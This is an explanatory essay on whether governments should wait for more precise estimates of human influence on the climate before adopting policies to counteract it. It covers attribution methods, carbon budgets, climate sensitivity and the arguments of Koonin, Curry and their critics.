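# Climate policy under deep uncertainty: whether to wait for precise estimates of human influence

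## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Climate policy under deep uncertainty is the problem of deciding how far to counteract human influence on the climate without exact measurements of that influence or exact forecasts of its consequences. People are warming the planet, mainly by emitting carbon dioxide. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024) notes that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, rates human-induced climate change as virtually certain. In *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, Forster and colleagues (2026) estimate human-induced warming at 1.37 °C in 2025, relative to 1850–1900. Governments know less about how strongly the climate will respond to further emissions, and less still about what their own measures would achieve. A government can act on a large scale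 now, act on a smaller scale and see what happens, or wait for better estimates while emissions continue.

"Offsetting policy" here means any government measure meant to counteract human-caused warming, whether by cutting emissions, removing carbon dioxide from the air, or reflecting some sunlight away before it heats the surface. The IPCC factsheet *Carbon Dioxide Removal* defines removal as taking the gas out of the atmosphere and storing it durably, and warns that removal cannot replace immediate and deep cuts in emissions. "Offsetting policy" does not cover offsets in the more common sense, the carbon credits that a company buys to count somebody else's cut or removal against its own emissions.

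### Why a policy is easier to reverse than its effects

Carbon dioxide is a stock pollutant, which means that the harm depends on how much has accumulated, and each year's emissions add to the total. *What is meant by ‘stock’ and ‘flow’?*, from the London School of Economics, explains this with a bathtub. Emissions are the water from the taps, and the oceans and plants that absorb carbon dioxide are a slow drain. The level rises as long as the taps run faster than the drain. The US National Academies' *Climate Stabilization Targets* (2011) uses the same picture to show that holding the taps steady doesn't stop the rise. Methane, by contrast, breaks down in the air within a decade or so, which is why an article on the website Skeptical Science calls it a "flow pollutant".

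*Frequently Asked Questions*, written for the IPCC by Allan, Arias and colleagues, reports that over the past six decades an average of about 44% of each year's carbon dioxide emissions has stayed in the atmosphere, while land and sea have taken up the rest. The atmospheric concentration therefore keeps rising. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that fossil emissions will fall by 0.4% this year, but that total emissions, which include deforestation and other land use, will reach 43.3 billion tonnes. It projects that the concentration will rise to 427.7 parts per million, 54% above its pre-industrial level. Even if total emissions had also fallen by 0.4%, the concentration would still have risen.

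This is why a government can revise a climate decision but can't fully undo it. A parliament can introduce or repeal a carbon tax in a single session, but the emissions from earlier years remain. Removing carbon dioxide from the air could in principle lower its concentration. According to Allan and colleagues, surface temperature would begin to fall within a few years of the concentration falling, though natural variability would hide the decline for decades. They report that permafrost would take decades to recover and the acidity of the deep ocean centuries, while sea level would keep rising for centuries to millennia even with large-scale removal. Removal on that scale does not exist. The Global Carbon Project calculates that methods other than planting forests and the like now offset less than 30 minutes' worth of a year's fossil emissions.

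Spending can also be irreversible. Power stations run for decades, and the IPCC's *Sequential decision-making* (2007) lists them among the investments for which uncertainty about climate policy is a concern. A country that builds or closes one because of a mistaken forecast does not get the money back. The decision therefore has irreversible effects on both the atmosphere and the capital stock, and irreversibility alone does not show which matters more.

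### Risk, an uncertain number, and deep uncertainty

People use "uncertainty" for situations that call for different treatment. The economist Frank Knight kept the word "risk" for uncertainty that one can measure, as Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2023), in *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users*, recount. With a risk, everyone concerned accepts the probabilities. Hot extremes come close to this. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* takes the kind of heat that land areas met once in ten years, on average, in the late nineteenth century. At 1 °C of global warming it comes about 2.8 times a decade, and at 2 °C about 5.6 times. An insurer could work with figures like these, at least while the warming level stays fixed. (Even then the 2.8 comes with a range of 1.8 to 3.2.)

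In other cases people agree on the model but don't know the value of a number in it. The standard climate example is equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual warming after carbon dioxide doubles and the climate has fully adjusted. An analyst who doesn't know the sensitivity can still assign probabilities to its possible values. *Robust Strategies for Abating Climate Change* (2000) illustrates this with a 50% chance of 2.5 °C and a 25% chance each of 1.5 °C and 4.5 °C. The analyst would run all three values, not just their average of 2.75 °C, through a model with assumptions about emissions to estimate the chance of severe warming. *Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow* (2025) treats uncertainty about sensitivity as the foundation of climate risk, and argues that any reduction in it should lead to better decisions and, with luck, cheaper ones.

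Deep uncertainty is worse than a wide spread. The standard definition comes from Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study for the American research organisation RAND. Uncertainty is deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

- the right model of how the driving forces of the future relate to each other;
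- the probabilities to put on the key variables in that model;
- the value to place on the possible outcomes.

The IPCC's glossary now has nearly the same wording.

The Antarctic ice sheet is the clearest climate example of deep uncertainty. Much of its western part rests on ground below sea level and is buttressed by floating ice shelves, and scientists disagree about how fast it could disintegrate once the shelves are gone. Kopp and colleagues show four probability distributions for sea level in 2100, each with a different treatment of the ice. One comes from a comparison of ice-sheet models, another comes from a simplified calculation of how Antarctica responds, a third allows tall ice cliffs to collapse under their own weight, and the fourth rests on expert judgement. Each distribution looks like an ordinary statement of probability, but there is no agreed way to weight the four against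 each other.

An analyst can at least show how much the methods disagree. Kopp and colleagues describe doing this by drawing an envelope around all the distributions and reporting the range from the lowest 17th percentile to the highest 83rd. Every distribution then gives at least a 66% chance that the truth lies inside the range, and the width of the envelope shows how far the methods diverge. This is more honest than picking one distribution. They also point out that the first three IPCC assessments treated rapid ice-sheet change as improbable and so left it out of their sea-level tables. Calling a change improbable implies some knowledge of the odds, so it is different from saying that the odds are unknown.

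Under the definition, disagreement about values can also create deep uncertainty. *Making Climate Decisions* (Bradley and Steele, 2015) uses the example of discounting, the practice of giving future wellbeing less weight than present wellbeing. The Stern Review, a British government study of climate economics, discounted future wellbeing very little, and only for the small chance that humanity dies out first. The economist William Nordhaus inferred a rate of around 3% a year from how people behave in markets. At 3%, wellbeing a century from now counts for about a twentieth of the same wellbeing today. Two governments could accept identical physics and still face deep uncertainty because they disagree about this rate, and no measurement of the climate would settle that disagreement.

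The label that fits a topic can change. Sea-level projections for the next few decades are much less contested than those for 2100 and beyond. Climate sensitivity is the textbook case of an uncertain number, but the uncertainty looks deeper when research groups disagree about its distribution. *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) reproduces an estimate with a much wider spread than the IPCC's range at the time. Bradley and Steele suggest a rough ordering in which global average temperatures are understood best, regional climate less well, and effects on food supply or health least well, because those effects also depend on how people respond.

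### Three unknowns that often get run together

"We don't know enough about human influence" can mean at least three things.

Uncertainty about human influence on the climate can concern how much of the warming so far people caused. Attribution estimates give a range for this. It can also concern how much more warming a given amount of further emissions would cause, or what a particular tax, ban or subsidy would change and at what cost.

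A little notation helps to keep them apart. Because warming is roughly proportional to the total carbon dioxide that people have emitted, net of removals, one can write

further warming from carbon dioxide ≈ *k* × *E*(*p*)

where *k* is the warming per tonne and *E*(*p*) is the net quantity the world will emit under policy *p*. Attribution concerns warming that has already happened and does not appear in the formula at all, though it is evidence about *k*. It is imperfect evidence, since past human influence combines the warming effect of greenhouse gases with the cooling effect of aerosols, the fine particles in polluted air. A strong response to the gases with a lot of cooling on top, and a weak response with little, can produce the same total. So a government could learn the human share of past warming to the second decimal place and still be unsure of *k*.

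It would also know nothing new about *E*(*p*). Forecasts of what the 1997 Kyoto Protocol would cost the United States show how uncertain this can be. The treaty text required a cut in greenhouse gas emissions to 7% below 1990 levels by 2008–2012. Some analysts expected compliance to cost up to 3% of national output, and others expected a small gain. *Robust Strategies for Abating Climate Change* traces most of the gap to different but plausible assumptions about fuel prices, technology and the competence of government programmes. It adds that this was one of the easier forecasts in the field, since it looked only about ten years ahead. A policy's effect can be hard to measure even afterwards. The Global Carbon Project attributes the fall in fossil emissions in 2026 partly to solar and wind power and partly to the energy shock from the conflict in Iran, so the fall is a poor measure of what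 any climate policy did.

Uncertainty about policy makes the decision hard to set out formally. The textbook method is a table with a row for each action and a column for each possible state of the world, and the columns have the same probabilities whichever row one picks. Bradley and Steele point out that if the columns are amounts of global warming, their probabilities depend on the row, because cutting emissions makes the higher-warming columns less likely. The outcome within a single cell is also uncertain, since the same temperature could go with good harvests or bad ones. Even the list of rows is uncertain. "Mandate solar-powered cars" may not be an available action, in which case the real option is to fund research into affordable ones.

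### "Predict, then act" and "act, learn, act again"

There are two broad ways to organise a decision of this kind. Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues call the more familiar one "predict-then-act". The analyst lists the possible policies, builds a model that links each policy to its consequences, and assigns probabilities to whatever the model leaves open. Each policy then gets a score,

expected utility of policy *A* = sum over all states *s* of [probability of *s* given *A*] × [value of the outcome of *A* in *s*]

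and the policy with the highest score is the one to adopt. Cost-benefit analysis usually works this way, often with great success. Where the science can set firm bounds on the problem, or where there are few ways to hedge, Lempert and colleagues themselves think it probably the more useful and reassuring approach, and it needs less computing.

Lempert and colleagues object that the score requires one model, one set of probabilities and one scale of values, which are unavailable under deep uncertainty. *Robust Strategies for Abating Climate Change* adds that people with a stake in the outcome will pick whichever probabilities favour the policy they already wanted. A defender of the score can reply that people still make judgements about probability even when they don't write them down. Lempert and colleagues largely agree. Their alternative starts from a proposed policy and looks for the conditions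 in which it would fail, and they accept that it also rests on subjective choices, including which models and which futures to examine.

Decisions also differ in how much prediction they need. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, describes an illustrative study of the reservoirs that supply Boston. The planners wanted at least a 95% chance of meeting demand in any year. The analysts worked backwards from that threshold to find the combinations of temperature and rainfall at which the existing reservoirs would fall short of it. The planners then needed to know only whether the region's climate would fall within those combinations, which doesn't require a detailed forecast. However, this division is coarse and groups mild shortages with severe ones.

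The other way to organise the decision is to "act, then learn, then act again", as the IPCC put it in 2007 when describing climate policy as a series of decisions over decades. A government takes a first step, watches what happens to the climate, the economy and the available technology, and then tightens, relaxes or replaces the policy. The IPCC had already argued in 2001 that policymakers should look for the best near-term course, given the expected long-term change and its uncertainties, rather than the best course for the next hundred years.

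This contrast does not depend on whether people use probabilities. Alan Manne and Richard Richels, whose 1992 work the IPCC cites for the phrase, did conventional cost-benefit analysis with probabilities. An analyst can compute expected utilities for a chain of decisions just as for a single one. Others drop the single set of probabilities and look for policies that hold up tolerably well across many futures, as in robust decision making. Both groups assume that there will be a later decision, and that the people who make it will know something that today's government does not.

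That assumption changes how the analysis treats waiting. In "predict, then act", waiting can look like preparation for a decision that hasn't started because the prediction isn't good enough yet. In "act, learn, act again", the decision is already under way, and waiting is one possible first step, whose consequences are compared with those of a small or large tax. Waiting may still be the best option. The comparison depends on what later decision-makers can expect to know, and more research doesn't guarantee a narrower range. The IPCC cautioned in the same passage that new knowledge sometimes increases uncertainty.

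## What attribution estimates say and which figures a decision needs

A government that waits for a more precise measure of human influence is usually waiting for a better attribution estimate. Nobody can measure the human share of warming directly, because there is no second Earth without human activity to compare with this one. Scientists infer it from differences in how each influence on the climate has changed over time.

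### How scientists separate human from natural warming

Greenhouse gases have built up at a growing rate since the nineteenth century. Sulphur pollution, the main source of cooling aerosols, rose steeply in the middle of the twentieth century and has since declined. The sun brightens and dims over a cycle of about eleven years, and a large volcanic eruption cools the planet for a year or two. Because these influences vary differently over time, each should leave a different pattern in the temperature record, and an analyst can look for the mix of patterns that best fits the measurements.

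Forster and colleagues use three methods to do this for their annual *Indicators of Global Climate Change*. The easiest to follow is the Global Warming Index, which works like this:

1. Estimate the forcing from each influence over time. Forcing is the change in the planet's energy balance, in watts per square metre.
2. Feed the forcings into a simple climate model, which gives a provisional warming curve for greenhouse gases, another for all other human influences, and a third for the sun and volcanoes.
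3. Scale the three curves up or down until their sum fits the observed temperatures as closely as possible.

In symbols,

observed temperature(*t*) = *a* × *G*(*t*) + *b* × *H*(*t*) + *c* × *N*(*t*) + *v*(*t*)

where *G*, *H* and *N* are the provisional curves for greenhouse gases, other human influences and natural ones, and *a*, *b* and *c* are the scaling factors. The remainder, *v*, is mostly internal variability, meaning fluctuations such as El Niño that the climate produces by itself. Human-induced warming is *a* × *G* + *b* × *H*.

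The scaling limits the effect of errors in the simple model. If the model were twice as sensitive as the real climate, all its curves would be twice as tall as they should be, the fit would give scaling factors of about one half, and the attributed warming would be about the same. Forster and colleagues note that their central estimate therefore depends only weakly on uncertainty about sensitivity and forcing. But for the same reason, the estimate alone can't be used to work out how sensitive the climate is.

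The error range comes largely from internal variability. A cluster of El Niño years near the end of the record could be mistaken for greenhouse warming, and a cluster of cool years could hide some of that warming. To allow for this, the analysts take 100 to 200 samples of natural fluctuation from simulations in which human and natural influences stay constant. They also vary the forcing history (1,000 versions), the response of the simple model (about 30) and the temperature record itself (200). Combining all of these would require around a billion fits, so they draw random samples of millions and look at the spread of the results.

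The other two methods rely on large climate models. "Kriging for climate change" starts with the range of past warming simulated by 22 such models, then updates that range with observations. "Regularised optimal fingerprinting" also scales patterns to fit the record, but the patterns come from runs in which modellers switch on one group of influences at a time. It measures internal variability by the differences between runs of the same model under the same influences.

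Forster and colleagues average the three central estimates. Their range is the smallest that covers all three methods' 5–95% ranges, rounded outward to a tenth of a degree. They call this range only "likely", the IPCC's term for a probability of at least 66%, because the methods could share errors. For instance, the climate models might all simulate too little natural variability.

### The human share, and how it can exceed 100%

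Forster and colleagues estimate that observed warming since 1850–1900 averaged 1.26 °C over the decade 2016–2025, with a range of 1.13 to 1.36 °C. They attribute 1.24 °C of it to people (1.0 to 1.5 °C). For 2025 alone, they estimate human-induced warming at 1.37 °C (1.1 to 1.7 °C). It is growing by 0.27 °C per decade (0.2 to 0.4 °C) and at that pace would reach 1.5 °C around 2030. Observed temperatures in individual years vary around the human-induced level, from 0.06 °C below it in 2022 to 0.15 °C above it in 2024.

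Dividing the human-induced figures by the central observed value gives the human share:

- central estimate: 1.24 ÷ 1.26 = 98%
- lower end: 1.0 ÷ 1.26 = 79%
- upper end: 1.5 ÷ 1.26 = 119%

So people caused between about 80% and 120% of the warming. This estimate is rough because it treats the observed warming as exact and uses a range for human-caused warming that was rounded outward. Before rounding, the three methods' ranges extend from 1.07 to 1.44 °C, which would give 85% to 114%.

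A share above 100% means that something else pulled the other way. If a firm's domestic sales rise by 120 while its exports fall by 20, domestic sales account for 120% of its growth. The planet warmed by 1.26 °C, so if people caused 1.5 °C of warming, the sun, volcanoes and internal variability together cooled it by 0.24 °C. If people caused 1.0 °C, the lower end of the range, those other factors warmed it by 0.26 °C, and people still caused most of the warming. Forster and colleagues estimate the combined effect of the sun and volcanoes at 0.04 °C, with a range of −0.1 to 0.2 °C, so internal variability or errors in the temperature record would have to account for part of either extreme.

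### Why the total is better known than its parts

The human total is the sum of a large warming and a smaller cooling, and scientists know the sum much better than either part. The estimates by Forster and colleagues for 2016–2025, in °C, show this clearly:

| Method | All human influences | Greenhouse gases | Other human influences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Warming Index | 1.21 (1.11 to 1.31) | 1.43 (1.11 to 1.72) | −0.21 (−0.48 to 0.07) |
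| Kriging for climate change | 1.22 (1.07 to 1.35) | 1.62 (1.26 to 1.96) | −0.41 (−0.71 to −0.10) |
| Regularised optimal fingerprinting | 1.29 (1.14 to 1.44) | 1.52 (1.30 to 1.74) | −0.23 (−0.40 to −0.05) |
| Combined assessment | 1.24 (1.0 to 1.5) | 1.52 (1.1 to 2.0) | −0.28 (−0.8 to 0.1) |

The Global Warming Index and kriging give estimates of total human-caused warming within 0.01 °C of each other. Their estimates of the greenhouse gas contribution differ by about 0.2 °C, and their estimates of the combined contribution from other human influences differ by about the same amount in the opposite direction. In the combined assessment, each of these two contributions has a range 0.9 °C wide. If their errors were independent, the range for the sum would be about 1.3 °C wide. It is 0.5 °C wide because measured temperatures constrain the sum, so a higher estimate of greenhouse warming requires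 a higher estimate of cooling from the other influences.

"Other human influences" include ozone, aircraft trails and land use, but the cooling comes mainly from aerosols, which reflect sunlight and change clouds. The effect on clouds is especially hard to estimate. Forster and colleagues put the total aerosol forcing at −0.96 watts per square metre, with a range of −1.58 to −0.40. The forcing from long-lived greenhouse gases is 3.58, with a much narrower range of 3.27 to 3.91.

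This is why a climate that responds strongly and one that responds weakly can show the same past warming. In *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years*, Boardman, Clarke and colleagues (2026) also note this ambiguity in climate models. The warming in the two cases diverges once greenhouse gases keep rising and aerosols don't.

A short calculation gives an idea of the size of the problem. The transient climate response is the warming at the moment carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1% a year, which takes about 70 years. Leaving out a correction term that Boardman and colleagues include, one can approximate it as

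transient climate response ≈ past human-induced warming × (forcing from doubled carbon dioxide ÷ past human forcing)

Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 4 watts per square metre of forcing, the value used in *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity* (Marvel and Webb, 2025). Forster and colleagues estimate total human forcing at 3.10 watts per square metre, with a range of 2.35 to 3.83. Even if we knew that human-induced warming in 2025 was exactly 1.37 °C, the transient response to a doubling could still be anything from 1.4 °C (if the forcing was 3.83) to 2.3 °C (if it was 2.35).

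If the forcing is instead fixed at 3.10 and human-induced warming varies from 1.1 to 1.7 °C, the transient response ranges from 1.4 to 2.2 °C. Attribution estimates therefore help predict future warming, in this crude calculation about as much as forcing estimates do, but even perfect attribution would leave a wide range for the transient response.

Aerosols also complicate the effect of policy, because they fall out of the air quickly and cutting their emissions soon exposes warming they had masked. When international rules on shipping fuel took effect in 2020, sulphur dioxide emissions from ships fell from 10.4 to 2.0 million tonnes in a year. Forster and colleagues estimate that this had added about 0.06 °C to global temperature by 2025. Closing a coal-fired power station stops its sulphur as well as its carbon dioxide, so in the early years it limits warming less than the cut in carbon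 dioxide alone would.

### The effect of further emissions

Choosing whether to adopt an offsetting policy means comparing a future with the policy to one without it. Past warming is the same in both but future emissions differ, so the figure that matters most for carbon dioxide is the warming per tonne, the *k* of the earlier formula. Climate scientists call this the transient climate response to cumulative emissions. It combines how much of the gas stays in the air with how strongly temperature responds.

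Open Risk Manual's *Transient Climate Response to Cumulative CO2 Emissions* quotes the IPCC's best estimate as 0.45 °C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63 °C. People now emit about 42 billion tonnes a year. Another decade at that rate would add about 0.19 °C, with a likely range of 0.11 to 0.26 °C. A policy that kept 100 billion tonnes out of the air would avoid about 0.045 °C.

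The estimate leaves some questions unresolved. Temperature could drift up or down after emissions stop, an effect known as the zero emissions commitment. The World Climate Research Programme is preparing a new assessment of both quantities. Warming also releases carbon from thawing permafrost, wetlands and burning forests. A study reported by Gizmodo finds that projections have largely overlooked these emissions.

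One common kind of policy depends directly on the figure for past warming. Many governments have committed themselves to temperature limits measured from pre-industrial times, so the warming to date affects how much carbon dioxide they can still emit. Forster and colleagues calculate the remaining budget for 1.5 °C roughly as follows. From 1.5 °C they subtract the 1.24 °C that people have already caused and another 0.10 °C for future warming from other gases and aerosols, which leaves 0.16 °C. At 0.45 °C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, this allows about 360 billion tonnes from the middle of the 2016–2025 decade. About 220 billion tonnes of that are gone, nearly all emitted since then. After rounding, they arrive at 130 billion tonnes for an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C, a little over three years of current emissions.

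Small changes in the attribution estimate have a big effect on the remaining budget. If people had caused 1.14 °C of warming instead of 1.24 °C, the same arithmetic would add about 220 billion tonnes, or more than five years of emissions. At 1.0 °C the budget would be nearly 670 billion tonnes, about sixteen years' worth, and at 1.5 °C it would already be exceeded. Better attribution would therefore help a government with a strict temperature limit determine how soon net emissions have to reach zero. They would still have to reach zero eventually, because any finite budget runs out.

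### Current ranges for climate sensitivity

The budget counts carbon dioxide in tonnes. To estimate the warming from a given concentration, analysts use the two sensitivity measures. Boardman and colleagues quote 90% ranges from the IPCC's 2021 assessment of 1.2 to 2.4 °C for the transient climate response and 2.0 to 5.0 °C for equilibrium climate sensitivity.

Two studies from 2026 disagree about the transient response. Boardman and colleagues compared 31 climate models and found, as expected, that models that warmed more between the decades around 1980 and 2019 have a higher transient response. From this relationship and the observed warming, they estimated a transient response of 1.81 °C, with a 90% range of 1.28 to 2.33 °C. Including the record years 2023 and 2024 raised the estimate only slightly.

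Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates*, argue that this kind of calculation gives results that are too low. The eastern tropical Pacific has cooled over recent decades, although most models simulate warming there, and the cooling held down the global average. If that was partly a natural fluctuation, the observed trend understates the climate's response. They filtered out their estimate of the fluctuation, also used satellite measurements of the sunlight the planet absorbs and the heat it sends back to space, and arrived at a range of 1.9 to 2.6 °C. The satellite argument builds on work by the Norwegian climate scientist Gunnar Myhre, who also sees the satellite record as a way to narrow projections in *Constraints on low climate sensitivity models*.

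The two ranges overlap between 1.9 and 2.3 °C, so both could be right. The disagreement is largely about the Pacific. If the cooling there is a fluctuation, it will reverse, and some of the warming it has held back will appear. But if the models are wrong about the Pacific, the whole method of estimating sensitivity from past temperatures is in doubt, because it works only if the models don't all share the same error.

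For equilibrium sensitivity, evidence from the distant past matters more. Around three million years ago, in the Pliocene, carbon dioxide was near today's level. Recent reconstructions put the planet about 4 °C warmer then than before industrialisation, up from about 3 °C in earlier ones, and some researchers have inferred a sensitivity as high as 4.8 °C. Cooper, Armour and colleagues (2026) dispute that inference in *Paleoclimate pattern effects help constrain climate sensitivity and 21st-century warming*. They ran five atmospheric models with the reconstructed sea temperatures and found that the Pliocene's smaller ice sheets and different vegetation and terrain had concentrated warming in the North Atlantic and the Southern Ocean. This pattern thinned the low clouds that reflect sunlight, which amplified the warming more than carbon dioxide alone would have. The enormous ice sheets of the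 last ice age similarly amplified cooling.

After correcting for this, Cooper and colleagues estimate equilibrium sensitivity at 2.8 °C, with a 66% range of 2.4 to 3.4 °C and a 90% range of 2.1 to 4.0 °C. The upper limit of the 90% range is 1 °C below the IPCC's, but it partly depends on a starting assumption. With a different assumption, the range becomes 2.3 to 4.6 °C. They also warn that losing the West Antarctic ice sheet could cause comparable amplification later.

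Marvel and Webb show how much such choices can matter. They took two published estimates of conditions in the last ice age, one with about 5 °C of global cooling and the other with about 6 °C, and used both in the same simple energy-balance calculation. One gave a sensitivity of 1.2 to 3.7 °C and the other 2.6 to 4.7 °C. Reasonable analysts also choose different formulas and prior probabilities.

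They identify three main lines of evidence: the record since industrialisation, past climates, and the physics of processes such as cloud formation. Only the first depends on separating human from natural warming. So even if the physicist Steven Koonin is right that human influence is hard to isolate in the modern record, the other two would remain.

### Would a different number change the policy?

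Before waiting for a better estimate of human influence, a government can check which values would change its choice of policy. If the same policy is best across the whole plausible range, the extra precision is not worth waiting for.

For a measure that cuts carbon dioxide, a simple version of the test is to adopt it when

cost per tonne < *k* × *D*

where *D* is the damage from an extra degree of warming, in today's money. The decision flips at *k* = cost ÷ *D*. Suppose, purely for illustration, that avoiding a tonne is worth $100 at the central value of *k*. Across the IPCC's likely range it is then worth between $60 and $140. A measure that costs $40 a tonne passes everywhere in that range, and one that costs $200 fails everywhere. Only for measures between $60 and $140 would learning *k* change the answer.

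The same test applies to the attribution estimate. If the modern record were the only evidence about *k*, and past forcing were known, moving human-induced warming to either end of its range would change *k* by about a fifth, and the $100 would become roughly $80 or $120. Adding evidence from past climates and physics would make the effect smaller. So even a perfect attribution estimate could change the decision only on measures whose cost is fairly close to their expected benefit.

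This case favors simple arithmetic. Up to a third of the probability lies outside the likely range, and damage may grow faster than temperature, so that *D* rises with warming. People also disagree about *D*, partly for ethical reasons, and therefore about the point at which the decision changes. But in that case, more research on *D* may be more useful than estimating past warming to another decimal place.

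Even a very low human share of warming would not by itself justify doing nothing. A net human effect near zero could mean that greenhouse gases hardly warm the planet, or that they warm it strongly and aerosols have so far cancelled the warming. The second possibility would be a reason to worry more, because aerosols disappear quickly once people stop emitting them.

The blogger justdean argues in *Climate Sensitivity* that a different estimate of equilibrium sensitivity would barely change what people should do. That is probably right about whether to start cutting emissions, at least for cheap measures, but too strong about how fast to cut. In Cooper and colleagues' projections for a medium emissions scenario, their correction lowers median warming at the end of the century from 2.7 to 2.5 °C and the 95th percentile from 3.5 to 3.2 °C. A government mainly concerned with avoiding the worst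 outcomes might reasonably spend less to guard against 3.2 °C than against 3.5 °C.

Different decisions need different attribution estimates. Global attribution matters for temperature limits, as the carbon budget shows, but much less for deciding whether an inexpensive cut in emissions is worthwhile. Regional attribution can matter a great deal for adaptation. Forster and colleagues cite evidence that summer monsoon rainfall over land in the Northern Hemisphere fell between 1901 and 2014, mainly because of aerosols. A water authority planning a reservoir would want to know this, since cleaner air might bring some of the rain back, and so would anyone proposing to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the air. But the data are often poor. Only 13.4% of the world's land meets the World Meteorological Organization's requirements for monitoring annual rainfall. A government deciding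 on a carbon tax has little reason to wait for better rainfall data, because the tax's effect on global temperature doesn't depend on what caused a particular region's drought.

Single-event attribution estimates how much human influence changed the odds or severity of an event such as a flood. A court dividing up the bill for the damage could need that figure. A city rebuilding its drains needs to know the odds of heavy rain over the life of the new drains. Those odds depend on future warming, regardless of how much people contributed to the last flood.

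## The proposals to wait and what each assumes

The case for postponing an offsetting policy until scientists know more rests on four premises:

- the information will arrive in time to use;
- delay costs little in the meantime;
- early action is expensive and hard to reverse;
- the new information could change the choice.

The premises needn't all hold perfectly for waiting to make sense. If early action is very expensive, a fairly costly delay could still be worthwhile. But if no plausible finding would change the policy, delay has no benefit, even if it costs nothing. The proposals below depend on these premises to very different degrees, and most include some action in the meantime.

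### Waiting for the climate data

Koonin was chief scientist at BP and later undersecretary for science in President Obama's Energy Department. In *Climate Science Is Not Settled*, Koonin (2014) accepted that people influence the climate and that carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. He considered it unsettled how the climate would change over the next century under combined human and natural influences. He argued that reliable ocean records covered only a few decades and that feedbacks such as clouds were poorly understood. He also argued that human influence was physically small, since by mid-century the added carbon dioxide would directly shift the natural greenhouse effect by only 1 to 2%. He concluded that it would take "many years" to isolate the human effect with confidence.

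Koonin wrote that uncertainty "need not be an excuse for inaction", and he backed faster development of low-emission technology and cost-effective energy efficiency as "no regrets" measures. He argued that going further depends on how much risk a society tolerates and how it ranks growth, poverty, the environment and future generations, and that scientists have no special authority on those matters.

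Two atmospheric scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, speaking only for themselves, replied on the blog of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. *A Response to Stephen Koonin's Call to Inaction* (Emanuel and Solomon, 2014) argued that the human signal had already emerged from natural variability over the previous fifty years, and that the forecast of warming doesn't depend on complex models. In 1906 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated by hand that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 4 °C.

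They also called the 1 to 2% figure misleading, because removing all the carbon dioxide from the air would bring the planet's average temperature below freezing. In a follow-up, Koonin pointed out that 3 °C of warming is only about 1% of the planet's absolute temperature of 288 kelvin. On that scale, the last ice age was about 2% colder than the pre-industrial climate. The percentages help explain why the human effect is hard to measure, which was his point, but they don't measure how much harm it does.

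Koonin's best evidence in 2014 was that surface warming had been slow for sixteen years. Emanuel and Solomon admitted that this was a puzzle, but noted that the oceans, which absorb about 90% of the extra heat, had kept warming. The slowdown has since ended. Koonin had written that the effects of carbon dioxide might eventually grow large enough to clarify matters. Waiting for that clarity is a problem because the warming would arrive with it.

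The Australian climate researcher Roger Jones, writing for The Conversation, described a simulation of how much waiting would improve projections of warming. It used observations since 1900 to narrow the projections of a simple climate model that included the main scientific uncertainties. Adding another ten or twenty years of observations narrowed the range of warming for 2100 only slightly and barely changed the best estimate. This result comes from one model setup, so it doesn't rule out faster learning from other kinds of evidence. Jones also warned that waiting twenty years would commit the world to more than 4 °C of warming, but that figure assumes a very high emissions path.

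Jones argued that cutting emissions would narrow the range much more. This follows from the formula for further warming, *k* × *E*(*p*). If the world emits another 3,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, the IPCC's likely range for *k* gives 0.8 to 1.9 °C of further warming. If it emits 1,000 billion tonnes, the range is about 0.3 to 0.6 °C. The second range is a third as wide, although the uncertainty in *k* is the same.

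He also doubted that new information would change the choice. Suppose a policy designed to keep warming below 2 °C has an estimated 25% chance of failing. Better models might change the estimate to 20% or 35%, and a government would then adjust the policy rather than abandon it.

Part of the dispute is about values. According to the subheading of Koonin's essay, we are "very far from the knowledge needed to make good climate policy". Emanuel and Solomon replied that this is a statement of values and does not follow from the science in the essay. They put the middle estimate of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide at about 2.5 °C, which they considered a serious risk already, and they thought the upper tail could be catastrophic. Pierrehumbert (2014) disagreed with Koonin too, and the "enough" in his title, *Climate Science Is Settled Enough*, is also a judgement about risk. Jones, who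 worried more about acting too weakly, read Koonin as worrying more about acting wrongly. More temperature data would not settle that difference. Someone could accept all of Emanuel and Solomon's science and still prefer to spend the money on something else. Emanuel and Solomon agreed with Koonin that citizens should decide how much to spend, but they were less fair in accusing him of implying that we should do nothing.

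### Policies that are easy to change

The climate scientist Judith Curry is less confident that better data will settle the matter. Curry (2010), in *Statement to the Subcommittee on Energy and Environment*, calls climate change a "wicked problem", a term from planning theory for a problem that resists any overall solution and that attempted solutions can make worse. She expected a single global treaty to fail and thought the problem would need thousands of medium-sized solutions and millions of small ones. She uses the words "robust" and "flexible" for her approach, which can be fairly summarized as modest, reversible steps. Curry (2018), in *Climate Uncertainty and Risk*, recommends strategies that governments can adjust quickly as the science advances.

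Curry has at times gone further, as in 2013, when she put the human contribution at perhaps half or a little less and said of doing nothing, "I can't say myself that that isn't the best solution" (WGBH, *Uncertain Science*, 2013). Forster and colleagues' estimates now imply a much larger share. But her case doesn't depend on a more precise figure. In *Statement to the Committee on Science, Space and Technology* (2017), she argues that climate modelling has reached the point of diminishing returns for decision-makers, so she is unlikely to be asking them to wait for its results.

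Curry (2022) relies most on the premise that rapid emission cuts are harmful because they lead to expensive and unreliable power, more fragile grids and dependence on rare earth minerals. She thinks the biggest risk is that governments will spend money on cuts that barely affect the climate and then lack it for things that would help people sooner. She also says these dangers are better understood than climate damage, but the wide disagreement among the Kyoto forecasts is a reason to doubt that.

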